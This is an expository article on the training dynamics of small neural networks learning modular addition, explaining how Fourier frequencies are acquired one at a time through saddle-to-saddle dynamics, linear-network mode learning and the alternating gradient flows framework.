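# How Networks Learning Group Arithmetic Acquire Fourier Frequencies One at a Time

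## Modular addition, Fourier coefficients and training from small weights

Modular addition is addition on a circle of p numbers, 0 to p − 1. If a sum reaches p or more, we subtract p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. Small neural networks can learn this operation from examples, and researchers often use it as a test case because it is simple enough that they can work out what the trained network computes. They usually find a set of cosine waves of different frequencies inside the network.

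If training starts from very small weights, the network learns these waves one at a time. Its error stays almost level, falls sharply, levels off and falls again, and each fall adds one frequency. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, gave the first theory of the order in which the frequencies appear, and most of the set-up below is theirs.

### Numbers as shifted vectors

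A network takes vectors as input, so each number needs one. Kunin and colleagues fix a list of p real numbers, the encoding vector x, and represent the number a by a·x, which is x shifted a places to the right, with entries that pass the end returning to the start. For example, if p = 4 and x = (5, 1, 0, 2), then 0 becomes (5, 1, 0, 2), 1 becomes (2, 5, 1, 0), 2 becomes (0, 2, 5, 1), and 3 becomes (1, 0, 2, 5). The network receives a·x and b·x and must produce (a + b)·x. Shifting the list by a places and then by b places shifts it by a + b places, and shifting it by p places restores the original order, so the shifts combine by addition modulo p.

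Most earlier work used one-hot encoding, in which the number a becomes a vector with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. This encoding is the special case x = (1, 0, …, 0).

The theory also assumes centred data, which means subtracting the mean of x from each of its entries so that they sum to zero. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is needed because the network has no bias term, meaning no learned constant that could supply the average. The paper also proves that no linear map can solve the centred task for any finite group (a set of reversible operations that one can chain together, such as the shifts). For the shifts, a linear map would have to output A(a·x) + B(b·x) for some matrices A and B. If we hold a fixed and average over all b, the shifted copies b·x average to zero, and so do the targets (a + b)·x, which leaves A(a·x)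 = 0. The same reasoning gives B(b·x) = 0, so the map always outputs zero and cannot solve the task. The network therefore has to do more than add separate contributions from a and b.

### Fourier coefficients

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of cosines, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the p positions. That number of cycles, k, is the frequency. For each k from 0 to p − 1 the transform gives one coefficient,

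x̂[k] = Σ x[c] e^(−2πikc/p), summed over the positions c = 0, …, p − 1.

The coefficient is a complex number with a size |x̂[k]| and an angle, called its phase. These determine the wave of frequency k in x, which is (2|x̂[k]|/p) cos(2πkc/p + phase). For a list of real numbers, the coefficients at k and p − k have equal size and opposite phase. Together they make up one cosine, so they count as a single frequency. (When p is even, k and p − k coincide at k = p/2, and the wave there has half the amplitude the formula gives.) The coefficient at k = 0 is the sum of the entries, which centring sets to zero.

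An example on six points, with x = (3, 4, −3, −5, 0, 1):

| Position c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1: 4 cos(60°·c) | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| Frequency 2: 2 cos(120°·c − 120°) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Sum, which is x | 3 | 4 | −3 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

The list is a sum of two waves, although it looks irregular. Its coefficient has size 12 and phase 0 at frequency 1, and size 6 and phase −120° at frequency 2. The coefficient at frequency 3 is zero.

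Shifting x by one place keeps the heights of the waves and changes only their phases. Frequency 1 turns by 60° and frequency 2 by 120°. In general, a shift by a places turns frequency k by an angle of 2πka/p. Fourier coefficients suit modular addition well because, at each frequency, the numbers a and b appear as two angles, the correct output has the sum of those angles, and angles wrap around at 360° just as the numbers wrap around at p. Modular addition therefore splits into separate problems, one per frequency, and each requires only adding two angles.

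For the one-hot vector, the sum in the formula has a single non-zero term, so every coefficient has size 1. Centring removes the coefficient at k = 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Centred one-hot inputs therefore contain every non-zero frequency at equal strength, whereas a general x can contain some frequencies strongly and others weakly or not at all.

### The quadratic network

The network has one hidden layer of H neurons. Each neuron carries three weight vectors of length p: u for the first input, v for the second and w for the output. It computes

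(⟨u, a·x⟩ + ⟨v, b·x⟩)² w,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the entrywise products. The neuron forms one number from each input, adds the two, squares the result and multiplies the vector w by it. The output f of the network is the sum over all H neurons.

Expanding the square gives a term in a alone, a term in b alone and the cross term 2⟨u, a·x⟩⟨v, b·x⟩. Only the cross term multiplies the two inputs together, which a linear map cannot do. If u and v are both cosines of frequency k, then ⟨u, a·x⟩ depends only on the frequency-k part of x and equals |x̂[k]| cos α, where α is 2πka/p plus a constant. Similarly, ⟨v, b·x⟩ is proportional to cos β, where β is 2πkb/p plus a constant. The cross term is therefore proportional to 2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β). The first of these cosines depends on a and b only through their sum. The rest of the neuron's output is unwanted, and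 several neurons of the same frequency must together cancel it.

Training lowers the squared loss, averaged over all p² pairs of numbers:

L = (1/p²) Σ ½ ‖(a + b)·x − f(a·x, b·x)‖².

The network trains on the whole addition table, so there is no held-out test set. Studies of grokking instead train a network on part of the table, which it memorizes before suddenly getting the rest right late in training.

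### Small weights and the saddle at zero

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit as the step size goes to zero, where training follows the differential equation dΘ/dt = −∇L(Θ), with Θ standing for all the weights. Theorists prefer gradient flow because they can analyse it with calculus. In experiments, researchers run gradient descent with steps small enough to stay close to the flow.

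The starting weights are random with scale α, and small initialization means α is much less than 1. In the theory, α tends to zero, so training begins very near the point where all weights are zero, and the shape of the loss around that point determines what happens first.

With all weights at zero the output is zero and the loss is ½‖x‖². Take any set of weights Θ and shrink all of them by a factor ε. A neuron's output contains one factor from w and two from the square, so it shrinks by ε³. Expanding the loss then gives

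L(εΘ) = ½‖x‖² − ε³C + ½ε⁶D,

where C is the average inner product between the target and the output that the unshrunk weights would give, and D is the average squared length of that output. There is no term in ε, so the gradient at zero vanishes. Yet zero is not a minimum. Cosines at any frequency present in x, with suitable phases, make C positive, and in that direction the loss goes down. Flip the sign of every w and C changes sign, so in that direction the loss goes up. A point where the gradient is zero but some directions still lower the loss is a saddle point.

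The saddle at the origin is unusually flat. A textbook saddle curves downward in some direction, and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) shows this curvature. Here the ε² term is missing too, and the Hessian at zero is zero. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) describes the same difficulty in deep networks, where an analysis by second derivatives can miss the saddle at the origin altogether. Its formulas for escape time do not apply to this network, because they assume an activation function with positive slope at zero, and the square has zero slope there. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) also treats the origin as the saddle that governs the first part of training, for deep networks with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero.

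The flatness explains why the loss curve has steps. Near zero, the gradient shrinks with the square of the weights, so at weights of size 0.01 it is about 10,000 times smaller than at weights of size 1. The loss therefore stays almost constant for a long time, forming a plateau. As the weights grow, so does their gradient, which speeds up their growth, so the weights are tiny for nearly all of the plateau. Once they are large enough to affect the loss noticeably, it drops quickly.

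Training may not fit the whole target in one drop of the loss. Suppose some neurons have grown and reached their best joint fit, while the others are still at zero. The gradient is zero there too, and if part of the target remains unfitted, this point can also be a saddle. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training lingers near one such point, leaves it quickly and lingers near the next. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured this behaviour for networks without any nonlinearity and proved the passage from the first saddle to the second. They also showed that in very wide networks a small-variance start lies close to a saddle, while a large-variance start lies close to a global minimum and far from any saddle.

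It is not yet clear how general this picture is. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proposes a framework meant to cover many kinds of network, but proofs cover fewer cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data. It describes a proof for the entire course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

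### How Fourier features came to light

Interest in modular addition goes back to *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to fill in the gaps in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network had no information about size or order except what the table implied. When the researchers plotted the output weights of a network trained on addition, the numbers lay around a circle, and repeatedly adding 8 traced out the circle. They noted the circle but did not look for frequencies in it.

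*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The network relied on five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It turned each input into sines and cosines at these frequencies and combined them using the trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. For 433 of its 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation. The strongest evidence for this mechanism is that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

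In the same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) reached a similar result in a much simpler network, the two-layer quadratic one described above, with one-hot inputs. Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task. In each neuron, u, v and w are cosines of a single frequency, with phases that are random except that the two input phases must add up to the output phase. Gradient descent found nearly the same solution. In the trained networks, the sum of the input phases minus the output phase clustered tightly around zero.

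These studies explain the finished network well but its development less well. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, the formation of the Fourier mechanism and a final clean-up. But the measures they tracked keep or remove all five frequencies at once, so they cannot show whether 14 came before 52. Gromov reports when periodic weights form but does not rank the frequencies. Both studies used one-hot inputs, in which all frequencies are equally strong, so the data gave no reason to expect a particular order. This may partly explain why neither study reports one. More recent work examines the training process itself, including *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which follows two-layer networks through training to the final model.

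A general encoding vector makes it possible to see the order in which a network learns frequencies. In one experiment, Kunin and colleagues trained 18 quadratic neurons on addition modulo 20, using an encoding vector x built from three cosines at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5. At the start, when the output is close to zero, the loss is about 6.56, of which frequency 1 contributes 5, frequency 3 contributes 1.25 and frequency 5 contributes about 0.31. Frequency 1 appeared in the output first, then 3, then 5, with a plateau before each. This order matches the sizes of the coefficients, which suggests that size affects which frequency comes first but does little to explain how long each plateau should last. The separate steps are also odd, because every training example contains all three waves from the beginning, and the loss would fall faster if different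 neurons learned different frequencies at the same time.

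## How linear networks learn one mode at a time

Linear networks show the same staircase of plateaus and drops, and their training equations have an exact solution. A linear network has no activation function. In the two-layer version, a matrix W₁ turns the input x into a hidden vector and a matrix W₂ turns that into the output, W₂W₁x. Such a network cannot add modulo p, because no linear map can. But in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the order of its steps and the length of its plateaus from the data. Their solution shows how a network can learn in separate steps even when every part of the target is present from the start.

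### One equation per mode

The output is linear in x, but training is not a linear process, since the loss depends on a product of two matrices that both change. Saxe and colleagues simplify it by assuming whitened inputs, meaning that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network can learn then sits in one matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, where y is the target output. Up to a constant, the loss is ½‖C − W₂W₁‖², and gradient flow becomes

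dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁),  dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

The singular value decomposition writes C as a sum of modes, C = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …. Each mode pairs an input direction r with an output direction q, and its singular value s is the strength of the link between them. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

For mode i, let aᵢ = W₁rᵢ be the hidden vector that the input direction produces, and bᵢ = W₂ᵀqᵢ the hidden vector that drives the output direction. Their inner product is the strength that the network currently gives to the mode. Substituting into the first equation gives

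daᵢ/dt = (sᵢ − aᵢ·bᵢ) bᵢ − Σ (aᵢ·bⱼ) bⱼ, summed over the other modes j,

and the equation for bᵢ has the same form with a and b exchanged. The sum couples the modes. It vanishes if training starts from aligned weights, where aᵢ and bᵢ point in the same hidden direction and different modes use perpendicular hidden directions. It then stays zero for the rest of training, so each mode evolves on its own.

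Only the lengths a and b of the two vectors still change. They obey da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab), so a² and b² grow at the same rate, and lengths that start equal remain equal. Write u for the product ab (a number here, unlike the weight vector u of the quadratic network). Then du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), which for equal lengths is

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. Its solution is

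u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u(0) − 1) e^(−2st)),

and u reaches half its final value at t = ln(s/u(0) − 1)/(2s).

If two modes of strength 4 and 1 both start at u(0) = 0.001, the stronger one is half learned at t = 1.04 and the weaker one at t = 3.45.

| Time t | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, mode of strength 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1.71 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
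| u, mode of strength 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Loss | 8.50 | 8.28 | 3.12 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

During training, each mode's u follows an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat, is steepest at half height and levels off at s. The loss is the sum of ½(s − u)² over the modes, so it drops by about 8 when the strong mode rises and by about 0.5 when the weak one does.

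### The wait and the rise

While u is much smaller than s, the equation is close to du/dt = 2su, and u grows like u(0)e^(2st). It therefore takes about ln(s/u(0))/(2s) for u to reach any fixed fraction of s. This time increases only logarithmically as u(0) shrinks, and it is shorter for stronger modes, which have larger s.

The rise is different. The equation contains no explicit time, so once u reaches 10% of s, the rest of its path is the same wherever it started. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/(2s), about 2.2/s. That is 0.55 for the mode of strength 4 and 2.2 for the mode of strength 1, at any u(0). Shrinking the start stretches the waits and leaves the rises alone, which is how a smooth curve turns into a staircase:

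| u(0) | Strength 4 half learned | Strength 1 half learned | Time from 90% of the strong mode to 10% of the weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.04 | 3.45 | 1.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.90 | 6.91 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.76 | 10.36 | 6.2 |

Both modes grow from the start. By the time the strong mode is half learned, it has grown 2,000-fold, while the weak one has grown eightfold to 0.008, which is too small to show in the loss. The steps come from exponential growth at unequal rates and do not require anything to hold the weak mode back.

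The growth is exponential because the gradient for each of the two layers contains the other layer as a factor, which makes a mode grow in proportion to its current size. *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2019) compares this with a single matrix W trained on the same loss. If the inputs are whitened and W starts at zero, then W(t) = (1 − e^(−t))C. Every mode is then half learned at t = 0.69, whatever its strength, and the loss has no steps. The two models can represent the same functions, so the difference comes entirely from the training dynamics.

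### Starting from random weights

The assumption that the weights start aligned with the singular vectors of C seems the weakest, because nobody training a network knows those vectors in advance. Saxe and colleagues tested it by simulating a network that started from small random weights. They trained it on 32 mutually perpendicular inputs, each with a target of 1,000 features generated from a tree-shaped hierarchy. For the seven modes they plotted, the formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well.

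*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) explains why a random start does little harm. Suppose a network has one output, and its target is s times the component of the input along a unit vector β. While the weights are near zero, the terms that are cubic in the weights are negligible, and gradient flow reduces to a linear equation. The solution grows like e^(st) along β and stays constant in every other input direction. After a time equal to a few multiples of 1/s, the part along β dominates, and the weights are close to aligned.

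The time the weights take to find their direction does not depend on the starting scale, because multiplying the starting weights by a constant multiplies the whole solution of a linear equation by the same constant. But the loss begins to fall only at about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ is the starting scale. If σ is small enough, the weights find their direction while the loss is still flat. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment. They also saw it in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Their measure of alignment compares the labels with the network's tangent kernel, a table of inner products between the gradients at different training examples. This measure settled at around t = 50, and the loss began to fall at around t = 300.

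With several outputs there are several modes, and silent alignment, as Atanasov and colleagues define it, requires the slowest alignment to finish before the fastest learning begins. Their condition is that 1/s_min be much smaller than (1/s_max) log(s_max/u(0)). For strengths 4 and 1 and u(0) = 0.001, the two sides are 1 and about 2, which are barely separated. The right side grows only logarithmically as u(0) shrinks, so even u(0) = 10⁻⁹ raises it only to 5.5. Atanasov and colleagues describe their derivation as informal because they chose transparency over rigour.

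*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) gives a rigorous version. It starts with W₂ at zero and W₁ at √(2ρ) times a random matrix with perpendicular rows of unit length, then lets ρ go to zero. With whitened inputs, a closed formula gives the weights at all times. It shows that at any fixed time t the output W₂W₁ has size proportional to ρ, so in the limit the loss has not changed, while the directions in the output approach a limit that does not depend on ρ. By time t, a mode of strength s has grown by a factor of about e^(2st), so the strongest modes dominate. The squared distance between the k leading directions of the network and those of C shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s_k − s_(k+1))t), which is e^(−6t) for strengths 4 and 1.

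To make the growth of the modes visible, Martin and colleagues measure time in the longer unit log(1/ρ). They prove that, as ρ goes to zero, the learned strength of a mode with singular value σ (the strength s above) jumps from zero to its full value at rescaled time 1/(2σ). Modes of strength 4 and 1 therefore jump at times 1/8 and 1/2. These times agree with the logistic solution, where the half-learning time divided by log(1/u(0)) tends to 1/(2s). Between jumps, the network computes exactly the modes already learned, and its weights are at a saddle point of the loss.

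Gidel and colleagues had already proved the same staircase limit for aligned initializations, and Martin and colleagues present their finite-size version as a known mechanism that they recall for completeness. They add an account of the alignment that precedes the staircase and of how very large networks behave. When the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs all grow in proportion, the singular values of C become closely spaced, and the steps merge into a continuous front that moves from strong modes to weak ones. The loss then falls smoothly, even from a vanishingly small initialization.

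The modes are therefore learned in distinct steps only if their strengths are well separated. Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights start at scale ε, the weights along the second mode have size ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) by the time the leading mode reaches ordinary size, where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the leading and second modes. With ε = 0.001, this size is about 0.006 for strengths 4 and 1, but 0.5 for strengths 4 and 3.6, so in the second case the two modes rise almost together.

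### Inputs that are not white

Real inputs are rarely white. Gidel and colleagues replace whitening with the weaker assumption that the input covariance and C at least approximately share input directions. If the inputs have variance λ along a mode's direction, the mode follows du/dt = 2u(s − λu). Its final value changes from s to s/λ, but its early growth rate is still 2s, so the order in which modes are learned and the limiting switch times stay the same. A linear autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input, satisfies the assumption exactly.

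They also measured how badly standard image collections violate each assumption, on a scale from 0 to 1. The departure from whitening was about 0.7 for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The departure from shared directions was only about 0.03 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.17 for ImageNet. The weaker assumption, shared directions, is therefore much more realistic, but the theorem still doesn't cover these datasets, because the proof of the staircase allows only a mismatch that shrinks faster than any power of the starting weights. A real dataset's mismatch is a fixed number. The proof also still assumes an aligned start.

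Atanasov and colleagues show that if the directions differ substantially, the first layer turns towards Σβ, the target direction distorted by the input covariance Σ, and then has to turn back towards β while the loss is falling. In their ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images, the less they whitened the data, the longer the alignment kept changing as the loss fell. Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to survive without whitening, because the covariance drops out of the equations near zero. But they expect that one can no longer predict the order in which modes are learned from the singular values of C.

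Gradient flow is also an idealization, but Gidel and colleagues prove the same stepwise learning for ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, provided that the inputs and C share their directions exactly. The step size must be below 1/(2s₁) and below certain ratios that measure the gaps between neighbouring strengths. For strengths 4 and 1, any step size below 1/8 is small enough.

### Adding one rank at a time

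Squared loss with a fully observed target is also a special case because all the modes can be read from C before training begins. In matrix completion, where the task is to fill in a table from a few known entries, no such matrix is available. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) studies a symmetric matrix W = UUᵀ under any smooth convex loss. While U is near zero, it follows the linear equation dU/dt = QU, where Q is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to W at W = 0. Components of U along the eigenvectors of Q grow exponentially at rates equal to the eigenvalues, so the component along the top eigenvector comes to dominate. This is a continuous form of power iteration, which finds the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by that matrix.

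After that first stage, Li and colleagues compare gradient flow with a procedure called greedy low-rank learning. The procedure gives U a single small column along the top eigenvector and trains until the loss stops falling. It then recomputes the gradient, adds a second small column along the new top eigenvector, and trains both columns together. It repeats this, raising the maximum rank of W by one each time, until no new direction lowers the loss. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, gradient flow from an infinitesimal start follows the same path. With a fully observed target, the procedure recovers the modes in order of strength. In general, the next direction depends on what the learned columns have left unfitted, so it can be known only once training reaches the saddle.

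Greedy learning also differs from the 2017 conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that small starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. Li and colleagues construct a counterexample in which gradient flow favours low rank instead.

Jacot and colleagues describe the same greedy search for linear networks of any depth, and they follow the weights themselves. They prove that a wide network behaves like a network with one neuron per hidden layer as it moves from the saddle at zero to the next saddle. They conjecture that it then behaves like a network with two neurons per hidden layer, then three. In a simulation of a four-layer network with a 10 × 10 target of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus, as the conjecture implies.

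The proof stops after one passage because it cannot guarantee that the flow escapes the second saddle. With up to three layers, the random start keeps the flow from getting stuck at zero with probability 1, but for deeper networks the proof gives only a probability of at least 1/2. The flow could approach the second saddle along a bad direction, and Li and colleagues have to assume that it does not. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this difficulty. In networks with more than two layers, the later saddles also curve in some directions and are flat in others, which complicates the analysis further. The theorem of Martin and colleagues covers every passage, but only for two layers, squared loss, whitened inputs and their special start.

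More layers also lengthen the waits. For L layers with aligned weights of equal size, Saxe and colleagues obtain du/dt = L u^(2 − 2/L)(s − u). With three layers that start at size α, the wait is about 1/(sα), so making the starting weights ten times smaller makes it ten times longer. With two layers, the same change adds only 2.3/s. For random starting weights, Jacot and colleagues similarly find that the time to escape from zero grows like log(1/α) for two layers and like α^(−(L−2)) for more. With more than two layers, alignment slows by the same power of α, so smaller starting weights no longer make alignment earlier relative to learning. In the three-layer simulations of Atanasov and colleagues, alignment still came first.

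Linearity is the hardest premise to relax. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves with the tanh activation, but they warn that this probably depends on the task, and tanh is almost linear for small weights. The square activation used for modular addition has no linear part at zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the data make some directions grow faster than others in a linear network, across all neurons at once, whereas in a quadratic network the random initialization makes some neurons grow faster than others. Kunin and colleagues accordingly track neurons individually, in a theory that includes the stepwise learning of linear networks as a special case.

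## Alternating gradient flows: dormant and active neurons

In a network with a nonlinear activation, some neurons can already be large enough to shape the output while others are still close to zero. Kunin and colleagues use this split to approximate training from small weights. Their approximation, called alternating gradient flows (AGF), alternates between two simpler processes, one for the neurons near zero and one for the rest.

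### Splitting the neurons

AGF applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose output is a sum over H neurons:

f(x; Θ) = f₁(x; θ₁) + … + f_H(x; θ_H), with f_i(x; θ_i) = a_i σ(w_i·x).

Here x is any input, w_i and a_i are the input and output weights of neuron i, and θ_i stands for both. The activation σ must satisfy σ(0) = 0, as the identity, ReLU, tanh and the square all do. The quadratic neurons used for modular addition fit this form if we treat u and v together as the input weights.

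If all of a neuron's weights are zero, a small change to its output weights alone doesn't affect the network's output, because they multiply an activation of zero. Changing only its input weights has no effect either, because the output weights multiply the activation by zero. The gradient for this neuron is therefore zero, and gradient flow leaves its weights at zero whatever the other neurons do.

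We can divide the H neurons into a dormant set, whose weights are all zero, and an active set. The loss then depends only on the active weights. Where the gradient of this restricted loss is zero, the gradient of the full loss is also zero, because the dormant neurons add nothing to it. Each of the 2^H splits therefore yields critical points of the full loss. The split with every neuron dormant gives the saddle at the origin, and the others give the later saddles if a dormant neuron could still lower the loss by growing.

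In real training, the dormant neurons are small but not exactly zero, so the network eventually leaves such a saddle. Predicting when and in which direction it leaves requires knowing how the dormant neurons grow.

### Residual and utility

Neurons influence one another's training only through the error of the whole network. Near a saddle the dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the output, so this error is nearly equal to the residual, r(x) = y(x) − f(x; Θ_A), where y is the target and Θ_A the weights of the active neurons. The utility of a dormant neuron is the average inner product of its output with the residual:

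U(θ; r) = average over x of ⟨f_i(x; θ), r(x)⟩.

A neuron's utility is high if its output resembles the residual, the part of the target the active neurons have not yet fitted. At the start, the residual is the whole target, and the utilities of all the neurons sum to the number C in the expansion of the loss around zero.

For a dormant neuron, the downhill direction of the loss is the gradient of its utility U plus a tiny correction from the outputs of the dormant neurons. In the quadratic network, the correction is about ‖θ‖³ times the size of the utility gradient, or one millionth of it when the weights have size 0.01. So each dormant neuron follows the gradient of its own utility, almost independently of the other dormant neurons.

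### Direction and norm

Let κ be the lowest power of the weights that appears in the utility. For an identity, tanh or ReLU neuron with weights near zero, the activation is proportional to the input weights and is then multiplied by the output weights, so κ = 2. The modular addition network uses a square activation, which adds another factor of the input weights, so κ = 3. Near zero, scaling the weights by c scales the utility by c^κ and its gradient by c^(κ−1).

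Write the weights of a neuron as a norm ‖θ‖ times a direction θ̄ of length 1. The part of the gradient that points along θ̄ changes the norm, and the rest turns the direction. Euler's theorem for functions that scale in this way gives θ̄·∇U(θ̄) = κU(θ̄), so the two equations are

d‖θ‖/dt = κ ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U(θ̄),

dθ̄/dt = ‖θ‖^(κ−2) P∇U(θ̄),

where P removes the component along θ̄.

The equation for the norm has one more factor of ‖θ‖ than the equation for the direction. At a norm of 0.01, the direction can therefore turn through a large angle while the norm changes by only about 0.01. The norm may double or triple, but a neuron of size 0.03 still has no visible effect on the output. The residual therefore stays fixed, as the approximation requires, and the loss stays flat while the neurons' directions settle.

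### Jump time

The approximation breaks down when a dormant neuron reaches a norm of about 1 and begins to change the residual. Kunin and colleagues take this moment as its jump time. To compute it they define the accumulated utility,

S(t) = ∫ κU(θ̄) dt, from 0 to t.

For κ = 2, the norm equation says that log ‖θ‖ grows at the rate 2U, so ‖θ(t)‖ = ‖θ(0)‖ e^(S(t)). The neuron reaches norm 1 when

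S = log(1/‖θ(0)‖).

For κ above 2, the quantity that changes at a steady rate is a negative power of the norm: ‖θ(t)‖^(2−κ) = ‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − (κ−2)S(t). The neuron reaches norm 1 when

S = (‖θ(0)‖^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ−2).

For κ = 3 this is 1/‖θ(0)‖ − 1. The wait is logarithmic in the starting size for κ = 2 and follows a power law for larger κ:

| Starting norm | S needed, κ = 2 | S needed, κ = 3 | S needed, κ = 4 |
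|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

The choice of 1 as the threshold hardly matters. Stopping at norm ½ instead lowers the required S by 0.7 for κ = 2 and by 1 for κ = 3, and both reductions become negligible relative to S as the initial norm shrinks.

The utility changes as the neuron turns, so finding the exact jump time requires an integral that is often too hard to compute. But the utility can't exceed its maximum U*, so the jump time is at least the required S divided by κU*. In a linear network, a mode with singular value s has U* = s/2, and the lower bound is log(1/‖θ(0)‖)/s. This bound agrees with the wait in the equations of Saxe and colleagues, where the learned strength starts at roughly the square of the weights.

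How tight the bound is depends on how much of the plateau the neuron spends turning. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the factor ‖θ‖^(κ−2), so the neuron grows by a fixed factor while it finds a direction, whatever its starting size. Suppose this factor is ten. For κ = 2, tenfold growth takes a fixed time, which becomes a vanishing share of the plateau as the starting size shrinks. For κ = 3, the neuron grows so slowly at first that the initial tenfold growth takes at least 90% of the whole wait. Kunin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of vanishing starting size, alignment is instantaneous on the timescale of the jumps for almost all starting weights if and only if κ = 2. For modular addition, the bound may therefore fall well short of the actual jump time.

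The random initialization also matters more when κ = 3. When κ = 2, a neuron that starts at norm 0.002 needs only 10% less accumulated utility than one that starts at 0.001, and this advantage fades as both norms shrink in proportion. When κ = 3, the first neuron needs half as much as the second, however small the two norms become.

### The algorithm

Jump times go to infinity as the starting scale α goes to zero. Kunin and colleagues therefore speed up time by a factor of the average required S, which is about log(1/α) for κ = 2 and proportional to 1/α for κ = 3. In this accelerated time, the plateaus keep a finite length and the drops become instantaneous.

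1. Place every neuron in the dormant set. The residual is the whole target, and every accumulated utility is zero.
2. Hold the residual fixed and let each dormant neuron follow its direction equation uphill in utility. Add up its utility along the way.
3. When the first neuron reaches its threshold, record the time and move that neuron to the active set. Keep the norms and directions of the other dormant neurons, which carry on from there in the next round.
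4. Run gradient flow on the loss over the active neurons together, with the dormant ones held at zero, until it converges. The neurons that were already active start from their previous values, and the new one starts from the direction it has just found.
5. Return any active neuron that has collapsed to zero to the dormant set, and compute the new residual.
6. Go back to step 2, unless no dormant neurons remain or the network has reached a local minimum of the loss.

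Kunin and colleagues call step 2 utility maximization and step 4 cost minimization. AGF outputs a list of saddle points with their loss levels and jump times, which together form a predicted staircase. AGF activates one neuron per round, whereas the similar account in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* allows a subset of neurons to activate at each saddle.

Step 5 is necessary because the starting weights are small. If the activation scales exactly with a power of its input, as the identity and the square do, gradient flow conserves the quantity c = (κ−1)‖a_i‖² − ‖w_i‖² for each neuron, so ‖θ_i‖² can never fall below −c or below c/(κ−1). With ordinary starting weights, c is usually far enough from zero that these bounds keep an active neuron away from the origin, but tiny starting weights make c almost zero, so the bounds no longer do so.

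### Why the proof works for diagonal networks

AGF replaces one differential equation with a sequence of idealized stages. Kunin and colleagues prove that, for diagonal linear networks, real gradient flow follows the same path as α goes to zero. A diagonal linear network is a linear regression that stores each coefficient as a product of two trained numbers. It predicts β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, with β_i = u_i v_i. Each coefficient counts as a neuron, with κ = 2. Its utility is g_i u_i v_i, where g_i = −∂L/∂β_i measures the correlation of feature i with the current error.

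The proof relies on Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, who had already worked out the limit of gradient flow for this model. They start every u_i at √2·α and every v_i at zero. Gradient flow is then du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i, and with G_i denoting the integral of g_i over time, the solution is

u_i = √2·α cosh G_i, v_i = √2·α sinh G_i, β_i = α² sinh(2G_i).

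This holds throughout training, including during plateaus and drops, even though g_i keeps changing. A single running total determines both of a neuron's weights, so the data and other neurons can only move the neuron forwards or backwards along a fixed curve.

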